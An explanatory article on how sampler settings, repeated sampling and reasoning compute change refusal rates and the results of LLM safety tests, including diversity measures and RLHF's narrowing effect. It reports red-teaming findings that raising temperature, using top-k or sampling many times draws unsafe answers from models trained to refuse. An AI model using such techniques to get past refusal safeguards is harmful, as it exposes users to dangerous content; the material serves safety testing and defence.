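# How Sampling and Inference-Time Compute Affect Response Diversity and Safety Testing in Language Models

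## How a language model's answer is sampled, and what a safety test sees of it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The software builds a reply to a prompt piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random, so the same prompt sent twice can produce two different replies. This hardly matters in everyday use, but it matters a good deal in safety testing, because a model can refuse a dangerous request once and fulfil it the next time, and a tester who asks once sees only one of those replies. The results of a safety test therefore depend partly on how the software draws replies, how many the tester collects, how much they differ, and how long the model reasons before it answers, none of which changes the model itself.

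### From tokens to responses

A language model writes its reply in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a fragment of one. Given the prompt and the reply so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from it, appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the distribution for the next position. The loop stops when the software draws a token that ends the reply or when the reply reaches a length limit.

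Write x for the prompt and y for a complete response made of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The probability of getting exactly that response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of what came before:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Every possible response to a prompt has a probability, which is tiny for nearly all of them, and together these probabilities form a distribution over responses. Each time the model answers the prompt from scratch, it draws a new sample from this distribution.

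Suppose a prompt asks for something that the developers trained the model to decline. The first token of the reply is "I", which opens "I can't help with that", with probability 0.98, or "Here", which opens an answer, with probability 0.02. If the rest of the reply always follows from its opening, then on average 98 of every 100 samples are refusals and two are answers. A tester who draws a single sample will pass the model on this prompt 98% of the time.

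At least among small models, it is not rare for a model to refuse a harmful prompt in one sample and help with it in another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the sampler's temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of chance draws). A second model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts did not get the same label all 20 times. Some of those changes were only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts with inconsistent labels across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases.

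### Choices at the moment of answering

Running a trained model to get a reply is called inference, and whoever runs it has several things to decide:

- Sampler settings reshape the next-token distribution before each draw: temperature flattens or sharpens it, and top-p and top-k discard unlikely tokens.
- The number of samples is how many complete responses to draw for each prompt.
- Reasoning effort governs how much a model works through a problem in writing before it commits to an answer.
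- Selection among candidates means drawing several responses and keeping one, by a vote, say, or by a scoring model's rating.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as a function of the prompt and a configuration, which includes the temperature, the method of drawing tokens, the length limit and any standing instructions to the model. A test result therefore applies to a model under one configuration and may not hold for the same model under another.

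*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) distinguishes two ways to use more computation when answering: parallel scaling, in which the model generates several independent samples, and sequential scaling, in which it deepens the reasoning within one. Other papers define the categories slightly differently. *Let Me Think!* (2025) counts every technique that is not parallel as sequential, while *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a separate "internal" kind, in which the model adjusts the length of its own output to the difficulty of the task.

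Parallel compute gives a safety tester more samples from the same distribution over responses. Sequential compute can change the distribution itself, because every token of the final answer depends on the reasoning text before it, and longer reasoning may make a refusal more or less likely. The reasoning is also sampled, so two runs at the same effort can reach different answers.

The two also differ in waiting time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. Processing the whole text at once, as in training, takes 96 successive steps, while generating it token by token takes 3,145,728 steps. With enough machines, a hundred short replies can be generated at the same time, but the tokens in one very long chain of reasoning must be generated one after another.

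*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared parallel sampling with sequential revision in two early reasoning models, using problems with known answers. Each model wrote 10 separate solutions in the parallel condition and repeatedly revised its own solution for 40 steps in the sequential one. For the same number of tokens, the separate solutions included at least one correct answer on clearly more of the problems. A safety tester can similarly count the prompts that produce at least one unsafe response. However, the result may not carry over to safety testing, because the experiment did not examine what makes a model refuse.

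### What a safety test records

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it from the military through cybersecurity to AI, and argue that it has narrowed from a broad exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual models. At Microsoft, it still means emulating real attacks on whole products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Chouldechova and colleagues use the term for any adversarial testing and distinguish two goals. Some red teams look for an existence proof, a single example showing that the system can do a certain bad thing. Others want a number for comparing systems or attacks. A lucky draw is enough for an existence proof, but a number means little unless we know how many draws went into it.

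A refusal is a response in which the model declines the request. Refusal is a poor measure of safety, although testers often count refusals as safe and all other responses as unsafe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes responses that open with a disclaimer but then give harmful material, and others that sound cooperative but contain nothing usable. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards.) The benchmark therefore uses refusal as an intermediate signal. It counts a clear refusal as safe. For any other response, it separately assesses whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it materially helps someone carry it out.

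The grader is the person, list of refusal phrases, or other model that makes this decision. The attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from the grader's verdicts, but the term is used for two quite different quantities. Maple and colleagues divide the number of unsafe responses by the total number of responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the other common definition, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of up to K responses is unsafe. With N attempts per prompt, this is called ASR@N.

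If 100 prompts each have a 2% chance of an unsafe answer, like the one above, and we draw ten samples from each, about 20 of the 1,000 responses will be unsafe. The unsafe rate by the first definition is therefore 2%, which estimates how often a person who asks once gets an unsafe answer. By the second definition it is about 18%, because about 18 of the 100 prompts will produce at least one unsafe response in ten samples. This estimates how often a person who asks ten times gets at least one unsafe answer.

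Safety coverage, meaning how much of a model's possible unsafe behaviour a test has found, is similarly ambiguous. One can count either the prompts for which the test found an unsafe response, which is ASR@N again, or the distinct failure modes among those responses. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) observe in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that a success rate does not distinguish a method that finds a wide range of failures from one that triggers the same failure repeatedly. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know which has happened, because fifty rewordings of one bad answer are close to a single finding for that purpose.

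### Changing the prompt, or drawing again

A tester can search for failures by rewriting the prompt, for example by translating it or wrapping the request in a story. The tester can also keep the prompt fixed and draw many responses to it. Hajra and colleagues call these input-space and output-space search.

Maple and colleagues sent 264 plain harmful prompts to eight open models, then sent the same prompts with known jailbreak techniques applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, though three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Much smaller changes to the wording can also matter. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, slightly rephrases prompts that the model refused, because a test with one fixed wording assumes that the model would also refuse a paraphrase.

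The two kinds of variation are easy to confuse, because an attack that rewrites a prompt fifty times also gets fifty draws. This can distort comparisons between jailbreaks and a baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each given roughly 50 attempts per prompt, with a baseline of one response to each unaltered prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, the best jailbreak succeeded for 88% of the prompts, and many of the others for less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later gave the unaltered prompts 50 draws each on the same model, at a very high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

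The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different graders. Chouldechova and colleagues also object that complying with many of these 160 prompts would harm nobody (one asks for tips on using dating apps), so the 83% doesn't measure danger. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the apparent effect of clever prompting may come from trying many times.

### Rare failures among many refusals

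After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hajra and colleagues hold that this typically makes unsafe responses improbable but does not remove them from the model's distribution.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues fits that picture. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. With one response per request, none of their three graders found a success. With 100 responses per request, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models locally, the strictest grader found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share near 42%. Some outputs counted as successes were incoherent, and Nguyen and colleagues don't settle how much the extra successes reveal suppressed behaviour and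 how much they are by-products of drawing so many samples. They offer suppression as a hypothesis, which seems appropriate given that the evidence comes from one old, small model.

If unsafe responses are rare, most of a tester's samples are wasted on safe ones. From a hundred refusals in nearly the same words, a tester can learn that failures at these settings are probably uncommon, but not what a failure would look like or how many kinds there are. Testers therefore care about response diversity, the degree to which responses to one prompt differ in wording or meaning. Differences in meaning matter more here, since "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I'm unable to assist" are the same outcome in different words.

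For three harmful prompts, Hajra and colleagues converted 1,024 responses from Llama-2-13B-Chat, a 2023 model, into numerical summaries of their content and plotted these on a plane. The unsafe responses mostly formed compact clusters away from the refusals, with some overlap that the researchers attributed to the crudeness of the summaries. If the separation is real, a tester who steers towards responses unlike those already collected should reach the unsafe clusters sooner than one who just keeps sampling.

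The variety that helps testers find unsafe answers also exposes users to them. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer 2% of the time and people send it a million times, they get about 20,000 unsafe answers, from a model that most one-sample tests would have passed. Someone who wants the unsafe answer can ask again. Among the 454 pairs of prompt and model that had produced at least one full compliance in 20 samples, Larsen calculated that the median pair would need two queries on average to produce one. This figure covers only pairs already known to fail. In the model Larsen studied most closely, the most unstable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, which is less serious than the worst harms testers worry about.

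Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, use a strict count that treats a prompt as unsafe if any sampled response to it is unsafe. They want to find out what the model can produce, so a wide spread of responses is useful. Larsen recommends low temperatures for deployment where safety matters, because the model then decides more consistently. These aims conflict when a developer tests a model at the cautious settings it will run at. The test matches what users of that product will encounter, but it can miss failures that appear at higher temperatures, which anyone with a copy of the model's weights can set.

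## Temperature, top-p and top-k: how the sampler changes refusals

At each position in a reply, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, known as a logit. The sampler converts the logits into probabilities, and the temperature T enters at this step. A token i with logit zᵢ gets the probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This formula is the softmax function. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, so the likeliest token gains at the expense of the rest, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest logit every time, which is greedy decoding.

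Suppose only two tokens matter at an early position in the reply. One opens a refusal and has a logit of 6, and the other opens a compliant answer and has a logit of 2. The compliance token then has a probability of about 0.03% at temperature 0.5, 1.8% at temperature 1 and 6.5% at temperature 1.5. Changing only the temperature, from 0.5 to 1.5, makes the compliance token nearly 200 times as likely.

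Truncation rules discard some tokens before the draw, and the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Top-p with a p of 0.95 keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95%. Top-k with a k of 2 keeps the two most likely tokens, however unlikely the second is. A newer rule, min-p, with a setting of 0.05, keeps only tokens that are at least 5% as likely as the top token. The table gives the compliance token's probability under each rule.

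| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.95 | Top-k 2 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0 | 1.8% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

At temperature 1, the refusal token alone has 98.2% of the probability, so top-p discards the compliance token, and no number of samples will produce it at that position. At 1.5, the refusal token has only 93.5%, less than the required 95%, so top-p keeps the compliance token at its full probability. At a temperature of about 1.36, the chance of compliance jumps from zero to 5%. The table assumes that the software applies the temperature before it truncates. If a program truncates first, top-p uses the 98.2% figure and discards the compliance token at every temperature.

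A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense at any given position. If the example included 100,000 such tokens, each with a logit of −10, they would together hold about 1% of the probability at temperature 1 but about 69% at 1.5. An untruncated sampler at 1.5 would then mostly write gibberish. Top-p would help little, because it would have to keep most of these tokens to reach 95%. Min-p would remove all of them and still keep the compliance token.

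Howard, Su and colleagues point out in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) that truncation rules like min-p have made high temperatures practical, which affects safety. Without truncation, a very high temperature mostly produces broken text. A grader may pass that text as a success, and Nguyen and colleagues don't rule this out for their own results. With truncation, the same temperature can produce a readable answer to a request that the model would normally refuse.

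### Why top-k looks so much worse than top-p

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, compared the two rules on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found a very large difference. For a given model, prompt and sampler, they ask whether there is any response that a grader would judge unsafe and whose probability is above a threshold. They call this the jailbreak oracle question. They set the threshold at one ten-thousandth of the probability of a typical response of the same length. Their program first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is unsafe, it searches the continuations that the sampler permits for up to ten minutes per prompt, using a grader's scores to choose which to follow first.

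At the model's default settings, temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, the program found an unsafe response for 24.2% of 128 harmful prompts. With top-k in place of top-p, it found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that when a well-trained model is about to refuse, the refusal tokens hold nearly all the probability. Top-p therefore removes the alternatives, while top-k still keeps k tokens, including ones that lead away from the refusal.

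The 90% comes from a search, so it does not measure how often people using top-k sampling would get unsafe answers. At temperature 0.6, the compliance token in the example has a probability of about 0.13%. An ordinary top-k sampler would draw it about once in 800 attempts, while a search that tries every permitted token would reach it almost at once. Even at the default settings, where top-p had already removed most of these alternatives, ordinary sampling found unsafe responses for 11.7% of the prompts, about half as many as the search found with the same number of tokens. The top-k result shows that the model still contains readable unsafe continuations, ranked just below the refusals.

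Lin and colleagues also found 30 prompts on which the search failed at the default settings but succeeded once they changed the sampler. They take this as evidence that safety training fits a model to the settings its developers normally use. They may be right, but some of the 30 prompts may have just needed more than the ten minutes allowed. At the default settings, the search succeeded on 24.2% of prompts and ran out of time on 69.5%, so it finished without finding anything on at most about 6%, or eight prompts.

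Developers often combine top-p and top-k, so a token can be sampled only if both rules keep it. The defaults that Lin and colleagues list for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 use both rules, but the temperature is 1.0 for Gemma 3 and 0.6 for Qwen 3. Comparing models at their default settings is therefore partly a comparison of samplers.

### How temperature affects the stability of a verdict

Larsen measured the effect of temperature with ordinary sampling. The experiment used five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with top-p and top-k switched off, to separate differences between seeds from differences between temperatures. The second column of the table gives the share of prompts whose five responses did not all get the same label, averaged over the four models. The other two columns cover only Llama 3.1 8B, with a different grader. They show how often the label of one sample, or the majority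 label of three, matched the majority label of all five.

| Temperature | Prompts with inconsistent labels | One sample matches | Three samples match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Temperature affected the models differently, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of inconsistent prompts rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. For Qwen 3 8B, it reached 17.6% by temperature 0.3 and hardly changed at higher temperatures.

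The model's decisions were less consistent at high temperatures, but on average it did not comply more often. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, which Larsen tentatively attributes to incoherent replies that fail to engage with the request.

Larsen advises testers to draw more samples as the temperature rises, with one per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. This is sensible for someone who wants a repeatable verdict on each prompt. When the samples come from all four temperatures, three samples give the same majority label as all 20 about 95% of the time, and ten do so about 98% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of small samples, because the one or three responses are among the five or 20 they are compared with.

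Three samples are of little use for finding rare failures, however, because the aim here is only to match the majority label. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer 2% of the time, there is a 94% chance that all three samples will be safe. If only one is unsafe, the prompt still counts as refused because the other two form the majority. An unsafe majority would occur in about one in 800 such tests, so the verdict is very stable even though the model sometimes answers unsafely. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer, a tester would need about 150 samples and would have to report each failure instead of taking a vote.

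### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding has no randomness, so the labels at temperature 0 should agree every time. The 7.8% in the table has two sources.

The hardware can make a model's replies to the same prompt vary. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that runs a language model processes requests in batches on a graphics processor, and the order of its additions can change with the size and contents of the batch. The logits then differ in their last digits. This usually doesn't affect the reply, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied, and after one different token the rest of the reply may differ too.

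Larsen compared the five greedy responses to each prompt character by character. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most of this variation is rewording that doesn't change the label. Qwen's five responses received different labels for only 9.2% of the prompts. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak testing, also reports that some models vary at temperature 0.

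The grader is the other source of inconsistent labels at temperature 0. Larsen's grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, yet the grader gave mixed labels for nine of them. Those nine are a ninth of Qwen 2.5's 81 inconsistent prompts at temperature 0. The grader's true share may be higher, because this check only works when all five responses match. For Llama, the same check found one such prompt in 643. A tester who wants a reproducible result at temperature 0 therefore has to control the server's arithmetic and the grader's sampler as well as the model's settings.

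### When temperature makes a model less safe

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, by Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), provided early evidence that the sampler can undo a refusal. According to Howard and colleagues, the paper showed that changing settings such as temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful answers in open models trained to refuse. Those models are now several generations old, but later work on reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, suggests the same effect.

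*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew five responses per prompt from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and counted a prompt as safe only if all five were safe. As the temperature rose to 1.2, the share of safe prompts fell from 30% to less than 20%. Changing top-p or top-k made little difference.

That measure is especially sensitive to temperature. If a model always answers half of the prompts safely and never the other half, half of its responses are safe and half of the prompts pass the five-response test. If it instead answers every prompt safely half the time, half of its responses are still safe, but only about 3% of the prompts pass. A higher temperature pushes a model from the first case towards the second, so the score can fall a long way while the share of safe responses changes little. Jiang and colleagues report a decline in the single-response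 measure too, but the figures of 30% and 20% are not the chance that one answer is safe. Their other five-response tests used sets of 50 or 60 prompts, so ten percentage points is only five or six prompts.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two reasoning models that the team had trained to decide, before reasoning, whether to refuse. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate rose sharply once the temperature passed 0.8. Raising p or k also made the models less safe, but less so.

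The weak effect of top-p and top-k in these studies is consistent with the large effect that Lin and colleagues found, because truncation matters when the unsafe continuation is in the unlikely tail. At its default settings, the 7-billion-parameter model that Jiang and colleagues tested gave a safe response only about 35% of the time on one prompt set and 48% on the other. Its unsafe continuations were often the likely ones, which no truncation rule would remove.

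Other studies found that temperature had little effect. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested three attacks on models that reason about safety before they answer, and the attacks worked almost equally well at all temperatures tested, from 0 to 1.6. But in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one attack succeeded 2% of the time at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1. In the paper's other temperature tests, success rates were too low to support a firm conclusion.

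Which result to expect probably depends on whether the model is already more likely to refuse or to comply. Under the softmax formula, raising the temperature moves the two probabilities closer together, so the less likely behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a strong attack reverses the two logits in the earlier example, so that compliance has 6 and refusal has 2. The chance of compliance is then 99.97% at temperature 0.5 and 93.5% at 1.5, so raising the temperature makes refusal only slightly more likely. One of the three attacks in *Strong but Brittle* also weakened slightly as the temperature rose.

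A weaker attack might leave refusal only slightly ahead of compliance, with logits of 4 and 3. Greedy decoding would then refuse every time, while at temperature 1 the model would comply 27% of the time. A tester who uses only temperature 0 would report that this attack fails. When the harmful prompt is unmodified and the gap is wide, as in the first example, raising the temperature makes compliance many times more likely but still rare, so a test with few samples may miss the change.

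Larsen's results fit this account. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, where a model's training gives less clear guidance, while at least 16 agreed for all 15 prompts about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts into these categories afterwards by keyword, so the shares are approximate.

### Keeping refusals at high temperatures

People raise the temperature to get, for instance, more varied stories or several different attempts at a problem. Howard and colleagues wanted to allow this without losing refusals, so they first measured how often refusals were lost. They sent 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts to seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters and noted which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then drew ten samples per prompt at temperature 2.0, with truncation to keep the text readable. On average, 91.9% of the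 samples for the refused prompts were still refusals, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

A model can stop refusing without giving a dangerous answer. Some of the prompts were harmless and had been refused unnecessarily, and incoherent replies also lower the 91.9% figure. High temperatures seldom turned a harmless answer into a harmful one. When a model's greedy reply was a harmless answer, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at temperature 2.0 were harmful.

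The remedy, refusal-gated decoding, begins each reply greedily. After each token, the software compares the reply so far with a list of the model's known refusal phrases. If the reply no longer matches any of them, the software discards it and samples a new one from the original prompt at the high temperature. If the match lasts to the end of the reply, the user gets the greedy refusal. Because the new reply keeps none of the discarded text, replies to a prompt that passes this check vary exactly as much as they would without it.

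A few tokens are usually enough because refusals are so uniform. With greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91 harmful prompts from one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began with the same words. At temperature 2, 43% of its samples for the refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. Many of these samples still refused, but with different wording, so the two-token example exaggerates how much a single draw matters.

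The gate raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. For prompts the model did not refuse, the median waiting time rose by only 2.2% to 4.3%, whereas writing a full greedy reply first would nearly double it. Separate prompt classifiers preserved about as many refusals, but they also sent many acceptable prompts to greedy decoding, up to 77% in one case, which removed the variety the user had asked for.

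The refusals still lost are mostly those with wording unfamiliar to the gate. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the gate missed 20.3% of the greedy refusals and sent those prompts on to ordinary sampling. About a fifth of the resulting replies were not refusals, so 4.3% of the greedy refusals were lost. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.1%, because the gate detected nearly all of its refusals.

The method only restores a model's greedy behaviour, so the gate lets through any prompt that already gets an unsafe answer at temperature 0. It also relies on greedy decoding giving the same result each time, which Larsen's comparison suggests is only roughly true on an ordinary server. The gate would make a product that runs at temperature 2 behave more like it does in a test at temperature 0, at least in what it refuses.

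### What commercial services let a tester set

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can use any sampler. Customers who use a model through its developer's API can change only the settings the API accepts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has restricted these settings in steps. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 did not accept both a temperature and a top-p value in the same request. On Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, setting temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error. Anthropic gives the same rule in its instructions for moving to Claude Sonnet 5 and tells developers to delete these settings from their requests.

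Whether a request can change the sampler settings depends on the model, so a tester needs to look up the rule for the exact model. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn in a November 2026 entry that text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the company's watermark if the request changed these settings, which implies that this older model still accepts such changes. Anthropic's *Migration guides* now cover newer models such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

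A tester who gets an error knows that a setting had no effect, but an intermediary may drop the setting silently. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, says it ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Sonnet 5. Someone who asks for temperature 0 will then get ordinary random samples and may report them as greedy. Someone who tests five temperatures will get five batches from the same distribution and may conclude that temperature has no effect on safety.

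Where the sampler is fixed, outside testers cannot lower the temperature to get steadier verdicts or raise it to expose rare failures. They can still change the prompt, the reasoning effort and the number of samples. Their samples come from the same sampler that other customers use, so the failure rate they measure applies directly to those customers. An attacker using the same interface cannot raise the temperature either. Only the developer, and testers to whom it gives special access, can run a temperature sweep on a closed model with a fixed sampler.

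Nearly all the measurements above come from open models, most of them with 14 billion parameters or fewer. They apply most directly to models that users run themselves, because those users can set the temperature to 2 and choose a truncation rule that keeps the text readable. Size alone may not protect a model under those conditions. The largest model that Howard and colleagues tested, with 27 billion parameters, kept the smallest share of its refusals (84% on the WildJailbreak prompts), while a 12-billion-parameter model from another family kept 95%.

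## How alike a model's responses are, and how this is measured

Ten responses to one prompt can differ in nearly every word and still give the same answer. How diverse they are therefore depends on what counts as a difference, and a change that raises diversity by one measure can lower it by another. Some measures compare the words in the responses, some compare numerical summaries of their meaning, and others sort the responses into classes and count the classes.

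### Counting words, distances and classes

Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses by the total number of n-word sequences, including repeats. With n = 1, it counts single words. The refusals "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I'm unable to assist" contain ten words and share none, so they get the highest possible score, 1. "Take the tablets before meals" and "Take the tablets after meals" use six different words out of ten and score 0.6, although they give opposite instructions.

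The score also falls as responses get longer, because common words recur. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses a variant that corrects for this by comparing the number of different sequences with the number expected from a random draw.

Self-BLEU measures how much a model's responses overlap in wording. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score for how many words and phrases a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each response against all the others and averages the results, so a high score means that the responses are alike. Because the score compares wording, a paraphrase lowers it just as a new idea would.

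To compare meanings, researchers often use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The mean embedding distance of a set of responses is the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs, where eᵢ is the embedding of response i and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. Paraphrases are usually close together, but contradictory statements about the same topic can be too. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training cut a reasoning model's embedding distance by 78% on prompts about contested values, but a classifier of logical relations still detected more contradiction than agreement among the model's answers.

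Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, group a model's responses to a prompt into classes of equivalent responses and count the classes. They treat two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. They labelled 1,000 pairs of responses this way and trained a classifier on them. Their program compares each response with a random member of every existing class, and a response that matches none starts a new class.

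The classifier agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs, and its errors matter most when there are few classes. If it wrongly separated equivalent responses 21% of the time, independently for each comparison, it would sort ten responses with the same meaning into about two classes on average. Its true error rate on near-identical responses is probably lower, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 1.76 classes in ten responses, but a difference between 1.8 and 2.0 classes still means little.

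A high count can also come from bad answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, averaged 6.74 classes, the most of the 20 models tested. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a utility score out of 10, which rates the quality of each response and gives no credit for repeats and less weight to later responses. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81, while Gemma 2 2B, which had fewer classes, scored 4.63.

A class count ignores how common each class is. If eight of ten responses give one answer and the other two each give a different one, there are three classes, but most users will get the first answer. The effective number of distinct responses takes the shares into account. It is the exponential of the entropy,

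exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of responses in class i. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.64 and the effective number is about 1.9. Three equally common classes would give exactly 3.

The Vendi score applies the same idea to responses that nobody has sorted into classes. It divides the table of similarities between all n responses by n, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. These eigenvalues describe how the similarities spread over independent directions. If similarity is 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the score equals the effective number, so it is again 1.9 in the example. Embeddings seldom separate answers to one prompt so cleanly. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a median similarity of about 0.7 between responses that expressed different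 ideas.

The table applies these measures to four invented sets of responses, with a similarity of 0.7 between classes. Responses within a class are identical, except in the first row, where the distance between any two rewordings is 0.11.

| Set of responses | Meaning classes | Effective number | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewordings of one answer | 1 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
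| Three answers, given 8, 1 and 1 times | 3 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| Three answers, given 4, 3 and 3 times | 3 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| 99 refusals and one unsafe answer | 2 | 1.06 | 0.006 | 1.03 |

The first two sets have the same mean embedding distance, and the Vendi score is higher for the rewordings than for the set with three different answers. In the last row, which resembles a safety test, a single unsafe answer among 99 refusals barely affects any of the averages, and only the class count shows it clearly. However, class counts grow with the number of samples, so they are comparable only between sets of the same size.

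### Why post-training narrows responses

One common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score responses from these comparisons, and further training makes the language model favour responses with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the reference model, which is the model as it was before this step. The training maximises

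expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the new model's distribution over responses, π_ref is the reference model's, and the KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second. The best possible solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, aims at the same solution.

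Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and about 62% of raters prefer the first. In the statistical model usually used to convert comparisons into rewards, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5. With β at 0.1, the first answer becomes exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the second, so its probability rises from 50% to about 99.3%.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, a model assigns a probability of 99.9999% to an answer that 80% of people prefer.

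If one of the two answers is a refusal and the other complies with a harmful request, the same formula describes safety training, and the narrowing is what the developers want. If the refusal's reward were higher by 1, the compliant answer would have a probability of about 0.005%. No finite difference would reduce that probability to zero, which is consistent with Hajra and colleagues' view that post-training suppresses unsafe responses without removing them. Actual training may stop well short of this solution, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

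Slocum and colleagues point out that β does two jobs. It determines how closely the model keeps to the reference model and also how varied its responses are. Their method gives variety a separate weight, α, which changes the solution to

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y) / α)

With α at 1, two answers that are equally likely under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.5 get probabilities of about 62% and 38%, which matches the raters' preferences. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with a smaller α, because quality declined as α approached 1. Doubling α relative to β made short stories more varied and produced much less broken text than raising the sampler's temperature to 1.4.

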